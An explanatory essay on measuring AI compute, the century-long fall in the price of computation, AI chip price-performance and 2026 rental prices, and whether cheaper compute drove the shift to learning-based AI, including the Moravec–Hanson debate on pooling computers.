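# Falling Computing Costs and the Shift from Compute-Limited to Compute-Rich AI Research

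## What computation is, what it costs and how it is counted

Computation, or compute for short, is the arithmetic and logical work that a computer does. Its price has fallen for more than a century, but AI research was slow to benefit. In *Figure from ROBOT*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated that the computing power available to an individual AI program stayed almost constant between 1960 and 1990, below that of an insect. After 1990 that power began to double yearly, and over the following decades researchers moved from programs built on hand-written rules towards programs that learn from data. A popular explanation is that the growth in computing power caused this move. Assessing that explanation requires a few units for measuring computation and a simple calculation that relates computation to money.

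### Operations, speeds and totals

The smallest piece of computation worth counting is a single operation, such as adding two numbers, multiplying them, or checking which is larger. Modern AI consists mostly of adding and multiplying numbers with a fractional part, called floating-point numbers, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Estimation*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP because chip makers generally do the same.

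FLOP counts the total operations in a task, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed. People often confuse the two. The primer *Transformative AI and Compute* compares the number of operations in a task to the length of a trip, which doesn't settle how long the trip will take because that also depends on the vehicle. Older figures, including Moravec's, are in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one step of a program, and it may do arithmetic or only move a number from one place to another, so MIPS and FLOP/s do not convert exactly. This matters less because the comparisons of interest usually span several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

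A chip's speed and a running time give a total. Take the H100, a chip that Nvidia announced in 2022 and that analysts now use as a yardstick, expressing the capacity of whole data centers in "H100-equivalents". The product page from NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for networks in which zeros fall in a regular pattern, and ordinary work runs at half the speed, about 989 trillion, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds. One H100 at full speed for one day would thus perform

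9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

and a thousand of them running for 30 days would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴. The choice of number format matters too. With cruder 8-bit numbers and sparsity the same page lists 3,958 trillion FLOP/s, so two people can quote speeds four times apart for one chip and both be right.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

These are all peak speeds, and real programs fall well short of them. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists the main reasons. Memory often cannot supply numbers as fast as the chip can multiply them. When a job runs on many chips, data has to cross a network between them, and some of the work does not divide evenly. A program's utilization is the fraction of peak speed it achieves, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs.

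Part of the gap between advertised and actual speed appears even on a single chip. In *LLMQ* (2025), an L40S chip doing one very large matrix multiplication, which is close to the most favorable task for the hardware, reached 270 trillion FLOP/s against an advertised 362 trillion. A consumer chip in the same tests slightly exceeded its advertised peak, so advertised figures can also be too low. Connecting chips reduces efficiency further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the overhead of one common way of sharing a model among 64 chips at 10 to 15 percent, and the idle time from splitting the model into four consecutive stages at 15 to 25 percent.

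One recent training run shows how large these losses can be and how to check a compute estimate. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. Each chip had a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the cluster would have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. But only 77 percent of the time went into work that was kept in the final model, and utilization averaged 18 percent during the steps the cluster executed. Multiplying the full-speed total by these two percentages gives about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

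The second count ignores the hardware altogether. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. To learn from the error, the computer works backwards through the model at about twice that cost, another 4. Hence a rule of thumb used across the field:

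training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for any one token, so only those enter the calculation. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹², or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within ten percent of the count from the hardware.

Either way, the run got about an eighth of the computation implied by the data sheet. Crashes account for part of the loss. The job recovered from them 103 times, and the cluster typically took roughly an hour to get back near its normal speed. Reflection also used the machines for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days.

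### Training and inference

The Beam figures are for training compute, which is all the operations used to fit a model to its data or experience. Inference compute is the operations used to run the finished model. Inference needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, instead of 6 for training. For Beam, that is about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so the model would have to process about 71 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as the training run above.

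Inference compute varies from question to question. A model that produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses on the order of a hundred times as much compute as one that replies in 100 tokens. Similarly, a chess program can use more compute to look for a better move by searching more positions.

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the process involves both running the model and updating its parameters. Reflection AI trained Beam this way for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips, using between 3.9 and 5.4 chips to generate practice attempts for each chip updating the parameters. Generating those attempts is mechanically inference, but it counts towards the model's training compute because the attempts are used to fit the model.

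Published training totals usually cover only the final training run of the released model and leave out the experiments that came before it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share of research computing budgets at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, also Chinese. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but they suggest that a method that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to run once may have taken several times that to find. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

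### What a dollar buys

How much computation a project has comes down to two numbers:

compute = spending × operations per dollar.

This is true by definition, and it is useful because the two factors have different causes. The first depends on what a university, a government or an investor will pay. Engineers and chip factories mostly determine the second.

The formula that Denain and Wu use to turn operations into dollars also works in reverse. Suppose a chip with the H100's peak speed rents for $2 an hour and runs at 30 percent utilization. One dollar then buys half an hour, or 1,800 seconds, and

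9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 1,800 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Denain and Wu allow for rents between $1.50 and $3.00 and for utilization between 15 and 35 percent in ordinary training. At the ends of those ranges, a dollar buys between 1.8 and 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so such a conversion can easily be off by a factor of two or three. For purchased hardware, the usual statistic is price-performance, which is speed per dollar of hardware. Multiplying it by the hardware's working lifetime in seconds and by its utilization gives operations per dollar.

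A third factor enters when the methods themselves improve. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new technique gets the same result from a third of the operations, every FLOP goes three times as far, and training compute multiplied by that gain is called effective compute. The gain always refers to some base year. Small made-up numbers show how the three factors can move separately:

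| What changes | Spending | Operations per dollar | Compute | Algorithmic gain | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | $100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Computation halves in price | $100 | 20 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Price halves, and so does the budget | $50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Only the budget doubles | $200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Only the algorithm improves | $100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |

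A lower price for computation does not guarantee that anyone has more of it to work with. The third row matches Moravec's account of AI between 1960 and 1990. Computers got cheaper, but funding shrank while the number of machines grew, so each program ran on a cheaper computer that was hardly any faster.

In recent years all three factors have risen together. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) assume that each year hardware delivers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, which implies that spending grew by a factor of 5 / 1.4, or nearly 3.6. Together, the three factors multiply effective compute by about 14 a year. Someone with a fixed budget of $1,000 benefits only from the improvements in hardware and algorithms. After five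 years, that budget buys 5.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation worth 172 of the earlier ones, so effective compute is more than 900 times as large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives similar rates for hardware and algorithms, about 1.3 and 3, but it takes the second from the same study that Gundlach and colleagues used, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

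A better algorithm improves the output of every machine already installed, while a better chip helps only those who buy it, and *GATE* (2025) builds this difference into an economic model of AI. Effective compute multiplies physical compute by a single number for algorithmic gain, as if that gain were the same at any scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found this assumption badly wrong for language models, because much of the measured gain came from techniques that save a far larger share of the compute on large runs than on small ones. Effective compute is still a convenient summary, but the more a gain depends on scale, the less sense it makes to credit algorithms and hardware separately.

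### Compute-limited and compute-rich

Research is compute-limited when the methods researchers can try depend mainly on how much computation they can afford. It is compute-rich when they can run computationally intensive methods at the scale where those methods work, so that data, ideas or time also limit their progress. Both are matters of degree, and both terms must be defined relative to a particular method.

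At 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the same $1,000 would pay for the training run in *Attention Is All You Need* more than seventy times over. That 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The $1,000 would cover about a fifteenth of the training run for ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020 that took some 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The first stage of Beam's training would cost over $6 million at the same rate. Whether a student with $1,000 is compute-rich or compute-limited therefore depends on the model they want to train.

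The largest laboratories are short of computation too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). That October, *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the company was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, judged from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on growth. One constraint is how quickly data centers can be built. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) described both companies looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were running late. Another is demand for tokens, which Sevilla (2026), in *Is a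 compute crunch coming?*, found to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. A laboratory can therefore have more computation than the entire field had a few years earlier and still turn experiments away, because its methods need more computation and it has more customers to serve.

Forecasters have overestimated the effect of such shortages before. In 2022 CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, predicted that growth in training compute would soon slow because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large runs caused communication bottlenecks between processors. It calculated that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times the computation of a landmark model of 2012, or growth of a little over fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has still grown roughly fivefold a year since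 2020. Beam's utilization shows that the obstacles were real, but developers overcame them by spending more.

### The thesis

The claim to test is that cheaper computation changed which algorithms perform best. While operations were scarce, programs did better if programmers built in knowledge of the task, because that knowledge saved operations. Once operations became plentiful, these programs fell behind general methods, chiefly search and learning, which contain little knowledge of the particular task but keep improving with more computation. Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known statement of this idea. It goes further than the claim of Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, that AI machines improve about as fast as researchers get faster hardware, which could be true even if the same kind of program had always performed best. If the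 thesis is right, general methods should do worse than hand-built ones on small budgets and better on large ones, and they should have taken the lead at about the time when projects could afford the larger budgets. The thesis would be weaker if hand-built programs gained just as much from the same machines, or if the winning methods would have run perfectly well on the old ones and nobody had thought of them. Breakthroughs on modest budgets would also count against it, and CSET thought it had found one in AlphaFold, which made great progress on predicting protein shapes without record-breaking amounts of computing power.

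## How far the price of computation has fallen

In 1909 the adding machine company Burroughs found that the same clerk took nine minutes to add long columns of figures by hand and a minute and a half with one of its machines. The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, used this comparison in a price history that runs from hand arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006. His series provides a check on Moravec's better-known one, which covers most of the same period.

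### From adding machines to personal computers

Moravec tracked how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. He found a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940, which averages about 19 percent a year, or a doubling every four years. He found a further millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, which averages about 41 percent a year, or a doubling every two years. He put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

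Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices and measured their speed relative to hand calculation. One unit is the work done in one second by a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. The costs below are in 2006 dollars, and each row gives the median for its period.

| Period | Speed (hand calculation = 1) | Cost of a million units |
|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | 1 | $458 |
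| Late 19th century | 6.5 | $146 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | $92 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,700 | $26 |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | $0.76 |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | $0.034 |
| 1970–1979 | 75 million | $0.0006 |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | $0.00005 |
| 1990–1999 | 40 billion | $2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2000–2006 | 840 billion | $1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

(Nordhaus's article prints $76.40 for the 1950s, but the growth rates he calculates from that column only work with 76 cents.)

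The two histories agree well on the electronic era. Nordhaus's median cost fell by a factor of about 540,000 between the 1940s and the 1980s, compared with Moravec's factor of a million, and a twofold difference is small over forty years of such rapid change. They disagree badly about the years before 1940. Nordhaus's cost fell only fivefold from hand calculation to the typical machine of 1900–1939, and even the best pre-war machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), an earlier version of the study, put the improvement over the whole century before the Second World War at perhaps a factor of ten.

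Part of the gap probably comes from what each author counted. Moravec divided speed by the price of the machine, while Nordhaus added operating costs, which for a mechanical calculator included paying someone to key in every number. The pre-war data are also poor. Nordhaus found only 12 devices from before 1940 with prices and speeds he considered reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same machine could differ by a factor of three. But he retells an anecdote that makes a thousandfold gain in office work hard to believe. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion abacus user added sets of fifty numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120. Nordhaus's figures are the better guide to what a calculation cost at the time, and they show the fast decline beginning abruptly in the mid-1940s. His statistical test places the break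 at 1944, so the history of AI falls entirely within the fast period.

Nordhaus states his growth rates in logarithmic form, which makes them look lower than the rates in most other studies. His 37 percent a year for 1945 to 1980 means a dollar bought about 45 percent more computation each year. His 64 percent a year after 1980 means 90 percent more each year, or a doubling every 13 months, which fits Moravec's account of the 1990s.

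Nordhaus's index links additions per second in 1900 to a suite of modern test programs, so it could drift a long way over a century. To check, he had a personal computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion on his index. Ratios between periods therefore look trustworthy. Price levels need more care, since AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* points out that the vertical axis of a chart in the 2001 version seems to be off by about seven orders of magnitude.

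The price of computation has also fallen much faster than the price of computers. Quality-adjusted US government price indexes for computers and workstations fell by 18 to 31 percent a year over various periods from 1969 to 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell by 51 to 58 percent. One reason is that a computer contains a lot besides a processor. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop.

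### What made computation cheaper

For most of this history the main cause was miniaturization. Smaller parts have less inertia, so they run faster and use less energy, and more of them fit in the same space. Moravec traces this from gears to small electrical contacts, vacuum tubes the size of a thumb, transistors the size of a fly, and integrated circuits, in which a photographic process prints many transistors onto one piece of silicon. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a given area of chip had been doubling every year. His later forecasts of slower doubling became known as Moore's law. The price of computation had already been falling quickly for two decades before his 1965 observation. Nordhaus also found that from 1982 to 2001 computing power grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law would imply, so counting transistors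 understates the gain.

Engineers have predicted the end of miniaturization more than once. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometers across, they warned that manufacturers could not print anything much smaller, that stray impurity atoms would ruin the components and that chips would overheat. Similar articles appeared in 1996, when details were approaching 0.1 micrometers. Moravec replied that solutions to the first set of problems had existed in laboratories for years, and manufacturers adopted them once they needed to. He expected the same to happen again, and chips did keep improving, though the pace has slowed. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that the cost of computation has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, even after accounting for new types of chip and cloud computing.

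AI chips have also gained from changes in design. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia redesigned its graphics processing units, or GPUs. GPUs originally drew images, which takes many similar calculations on different parts of a picture. From 2006 Nvidia built them around a large pool of identical small processors that could do other kinds of arithmetic too. This design suits neural networks because most of their work is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and the many multiplications involved can run at the same time.

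The next gains came from using less precise numbers. In 2016 Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic to its chips. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and the circuits that handle it are smaller and faster. Halving the number of bits generally doubles a chip's speed.

A year later Nvidia added circuits made for matrices, which it calls Tensor Cores. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock. The first Tensor Core multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third in one tick, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Together, 16-bit arithmetic and Tensor Cores raised the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's top chips about tenfold. By then the chips were approaching the largest size that printing equipment can produce in one piece. Since 2024 Nvidia has been joining several pieces of silicon into one processor. Smaller pieces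 are also less likely to be defective.

These improvements are very uneven. Across all of Nvidia's data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed grew 62 percent a year. Speed at 64 bits, which much scientific work needs, grew 20 to 40 percent a year depending on the type of chip, and has declined among the top chips since 2022. The speed at which chips can fetch data from memory grew 23 percent a year, but about 8 percent a year per dollar. The price of work limited by memory speed has therefore fallen far more slowly than the headline figures suggest.

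Part of the fall in the price of computation over the most recent decade is a result of the success of neural networks. Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic and Tensor Cores to its chips for neural networks, several years after they had begun to outperform other methods. The earlier fall in price, from the 1940s to the 2000s, had other causes.

### How fast AI chips improve per dollar

Recent studies of price-performance give doubling times from 1.7 to almost 3 years:

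| Study | Hardware | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best GPUs of each month | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
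| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips sold 2023–2025, weighted by spending | 49% | 1.7 years |

The choice of chips accounts for some of the spread. Epoch AI's 2022 study gave every GPU model equal weight, including many that no AI laboratory would buy. The 26 GPUs that researchers had used for well-known AI systems improved faster, but the sample was so small that the 95 percent interval for their doubling time, 1.54 to 3.13 years, includes the 2.46 years for all GPUs. Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had moved towards better chips over time, which would make the hardware seem to improve faster than it did. It recommended about 2.5 years as the more reliable figure.

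The number format matters at least as much. Epoch AI's main figures in 2022 were for 32-bit arithmetic, so they missed much of what AI developers gained by switching to lower-precision formats. For the same family of chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues found improvements of 31 percent a year with 32-bit numbers and 41 percent with 16-bit ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spoken of a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 13 months. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute such figures partly to comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones, which inflates the rate.

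In 2026 Epoch AI took a different approach and asked what the average dollar spent on AI chips had bought in each quarter. For every type of chip *i*, it combined the number sold, the price and a speed score:

performance per dollar = Σ (scoreᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

The score is the chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones gets the same score for both, so switching to lower precision does not by itself raise the score. The fraction is the total computing performance sold in the quarter divided by the total money spent on it.

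In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $32 billion on Nvidia's GB300, which offered 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. They spent another $15.5 billion on the GB200, which offered 1.76 times as much as the H100. Across all chips, including those with smaller sales, performance per dollar averaged 2.3 times the H100's, up from 0.9 times in the first quarter of 2023. A trend line through the twelve quarters rises by 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval from 36 to 66 percent.

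The series covers only twelve quarters, and growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. Growth calculated from the first and last quarters alone would be about 40 percent a year. The trend could therefore look quite different after a few quarters without a new generation of chips.

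A longer comparison gives some reassurance. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, and it delivers about 200 times the performance. Epoch AI makes that a 37-fold gain in cost-effectiveness. Over nine years,

37^(1/9) ≈ 1.49,

which is again 49 percent a year. The match does not independently confirm the series, because Epoch AI scored and priced both chips in the same way, but it does suggest that 2023–2025 was not an exceptional period. The disagreement with Del Sozzo and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. They used prices without an inflation adjustment, and on that basis Epoch AI's rate falls to 45 percent, close to their 41.

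The series has other limits. It uses peak speeds, which real programs rarely approach, as Beam's 18 percent utilization showed. It includes the price of the chip but not the rest of the server, the network or the building. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which presents a similar series, also notes that purchase prices exclude electricity and cooling. Epoch AI assigns most chips a single price for their whole time on sale, so the series misses discounts.

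It also values Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. This makes the in-house chips look very cheap. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, but an outside customer would have got much less for the same money. The effect on the average is modest because Nvidia received most of the spending. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 lowers the figure for the last quarter of 2025 by about 6 percent, although some other Google chips remain in the total.

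### Buying a chip and renting one

Many AI projects rent their hardware by the hour, and rents rose during 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that the price of using finished AI models fell over the year while GPU rents rose. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 中财网, gives figures from Ornn, a GPU rental marketplace. Renting a B200, a Blackwell chip, cost $8.92 an hour when the report appeared in early December, up 40 percent from $6.38 about three months earlier. The research firm SemiAnalysis recorded a smaller increase.

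Older chips have not become cheap either. In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A dollar buys 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at the $2 an hour assumed in the previous section, 3.9 × 10¹⁷ at $2.74, and 3.0 × 10¹⁷ at $3.53.

Hardware can keep improving per dollar while rents rise, because price-performance is based on what a chip costs to buy. Rent is the hourly price of a machine already installed with power and cooling, and it depends on how many people want to use one. Suppose an old chip costs $30,000 and a new one costs $60,000 and runs three times as fast. A buyer of the new chip gets 50 percent more speed per dollar. Now suppose demand outgrows the supply of working machines, so that rent on the old chip rises from $2 to $3 an hour and the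 new chip rents for $9. Each operation now costs a renter 50 percent more than before on either chip, and the benefit of the better hardware goes to its owner.

If data centers were plentiful, high rents would draw in more owners until competition brought them down. The data center delays described earlier slow that correction. According to the 中财网 report, a cloud company earns back the price of its chips in about nine months, and continuous rental at $8.92 an hour over that time brings in roughly $58,600. Chips stay useful for years, so rents at that level include a large scarcity premium and could fall a long way before owners lost money on the chips themselves.

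In late November that premium began to shrink. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. A Chinese summary of its reporting, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), says that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30 to 40 percent within weeks. The head of Featherless AI said he had leased Blackwell chips for three to five years at 20 percent below October's average. SpaceX, which rents out computing capacity, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10 to $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices for the large clusters used to train AI models were still rising. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* added that some AI startups were quietly trying to sublet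 servers they had rented.

Hourly rents moved much less. Ornn's figures show the B200's on-demand price falling 8.8 percent between November 8 and 24. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in the week to November 28, the B200 rose to $9.52 an hour and the newer B300 fell to $10.85. By December 4, the 中财网 report described spot rents, the prices for immediate hourly use, as broadly stable after a one-time dip.

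Contract rents can drop sharply while hourly rents hold steady. The hourly price reflects how scarce working machines are today, while a company signing a three-year lease also has to consider the chips that will arrive during the lease. The 财联社 report attributes the fall in contract rents to new US export controls, which left chips on the American market that would otherwise have gone abroad, and to weaker demand from AI companies facing higher borrowing costs and data-center delays. Those delays can raise hourly rents by keeping working machines scarce, and lower contract rents by leaving companies with fewer places to install new machines.

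The price increases of 2026 were a setback for anyone renting by the hour, but they were small compared with the long-term fall in prices. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement of 49 percent a year, chip makers need about ten months to offset a 40 percent rise in rents.

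## How much computing power AI projects have had

Between 1960 and 1990, spending per AI program fell about as fast as the price of computation. Moravec calls these years "the big freeze". General computer power grew about 100,000-fold in that time, while the machines that ran AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS.

### The freeze and the thaw

The few AI centers of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day. By 1960 the first reasoning and translation programs had disappointed their backers. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had made the US government afraid of another technological surprise, however, so it kept paying for AI at a moderate level. From then on, as 1 MIPS got cheaper, AI researchers bought cheaper machines of about the same speed:

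| Period | Typical AI machine | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | As much as a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | – | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

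Moravec's main explanation is money. Military research funding fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and the AI laboratories worked with small grants and aging equipment through the 1970s. Stanford's laboratory got a 1.5-MIPS machine late in the decade only because the manufacturer donated it. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then more research groups were sharing it. Moravec also blames habit, because some researchers still felt that the early machines should have been fast enough.

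The freeze was a little milder than the table suggests. Many people shared a PDP-10, while a Sun-3 usually had one user, so each researcher's share of computing power grew in the 1980s. Computer chess, oil exploration and intelligence gathering also escaped the freeze because they had regular access to much larger machines.

By 1990 a 1-MIPS computer cost so little that laboratories had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so they began to get faster machines as prices fell. The computing power available to a single AI program reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Nordhaus found that the amount of computation the same money could buy doubled every 13 months during this period, which works out to an increase of about 170 times over eight years. Most of the 500-fold gain therefore came from lower prices, and spending per machine needed to rise only about threefold.

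### Learning programs during the freeze

Records of training compute seem to contradict this history. A 2019 addendum to OpenAI's 2018 study of large training runs, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covered well-known learning systems from 1959 to 2012. Their training compute doubled about every two years, with little sign of the booms and busts in AI funding. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found a doubling time of 21.3 months for 19 systems from 1952 to 2010. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of about 120,000 in thirty years, close to Moravec's figure for computers in general.

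Both accounts can be right, because Moravec measured speed and the other two studies counted total operations. The trend line from Sevilla and colleagues passes through roughly 7 × 10⁵ FLOP in 1960 and 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP in 1990. If each instruction performs one operation, a 1-MIPS machine takes less than a second to perform the 1960 number of operations and about a day to perform the 1990 number. Researchers could train programs with 100,000 times as much computation on machines that were hardly faster, by letting the training run longer.

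This weakens Moravec's explanation as applied to learning programs. In 1960 a researcher who could get a machine overnight could have used thousands of times the typical amount of computation, so something else must have been holding these programs back, perhaps small memories, a lack of data or researchers not knowing what to try. The explanation works better for programs that have to keep up with events, such as a robot's vision system, because running them longer doesn't help. The evidence is thin, since it covers only nineteen systems over 58 years and OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in its older estimates.

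### The typical machine or the largest one

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress in AI depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest computer anyone in the field has. If it depends on the typical computer, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the largest, Moravec needed to show what computers the best-equipped researchers had between 1960 and 1990. Hanson believed that some of them had used Connection Machines, which combined thousands of small processors.

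Moravec replied that AI researchers had never been able to afford a serious supercomputer, even by pooling decades of equipment money. Only a handful existed, and most were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Several AI laboratories did receive Connection Machines but hardly used them. Moravec had spent a 1992 sabbatical trying to fit a robot-mapping program onto one with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, equal to two of the workstations on his desk.

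Moravec also considered what pooling computers could have achieved. Moving all the computers to 1 percent of AI sites would have given each of those sites 100 times as much computing power, a lead of about seven years when power doubles yearly. But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that those sites would still have had ten times their old computing power, a lead of more than three years, so by Moravec's own logic the field should have pooled its computers.

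Moravec then wrote down a small model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a baseline computer with support. The baseline computer runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, the price of computation halves every year, and human-level AI needs a machine of 10⁸ MIPS. If each researcher has *m* times the baseline computing power, the wait in years is

log₂(10⁸ / (100 × m)),

which Moravec rounds up. The last column below multiplies the number of researchers by the number of years.

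| Researchers | Computing power per researcher (*m*) | Human-level AI arrives | Researcher-years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | Year 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | Year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | Year 14 | 140 |

The smaller groups don't spend the whole budget. Ten researchers with $10 million computers cost about $101 million a year, compared with $200 million for the original thousand. Spending the difference on hardware would save roughly another year.

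The model has no term for the work of figuring out how to build the AI. Under its assumptions, the software will be ready when the hardware is, even if ten people have to do in 140 researcher-years what a thousand would have done in 20,000. Moravec did not believe they could, because he thought progress depends on trial and error and a good deal of luck, which takes many people making many attempts. Hanson said that a complete model would need the number of trials required, the cost of each, and a formula for how quickly researchers and computers together produce successful ones. He noted that without any penalty for hiring too many people at once, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

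Trials also use computation, and Denain and Wu's low figures for final training runs suggest that a laboratory with just enough computing power to run a human-level AI would have far too little to develop one. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone suddenly gave a few researchers enormous computers, but he still held that computing power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of the 1990s.

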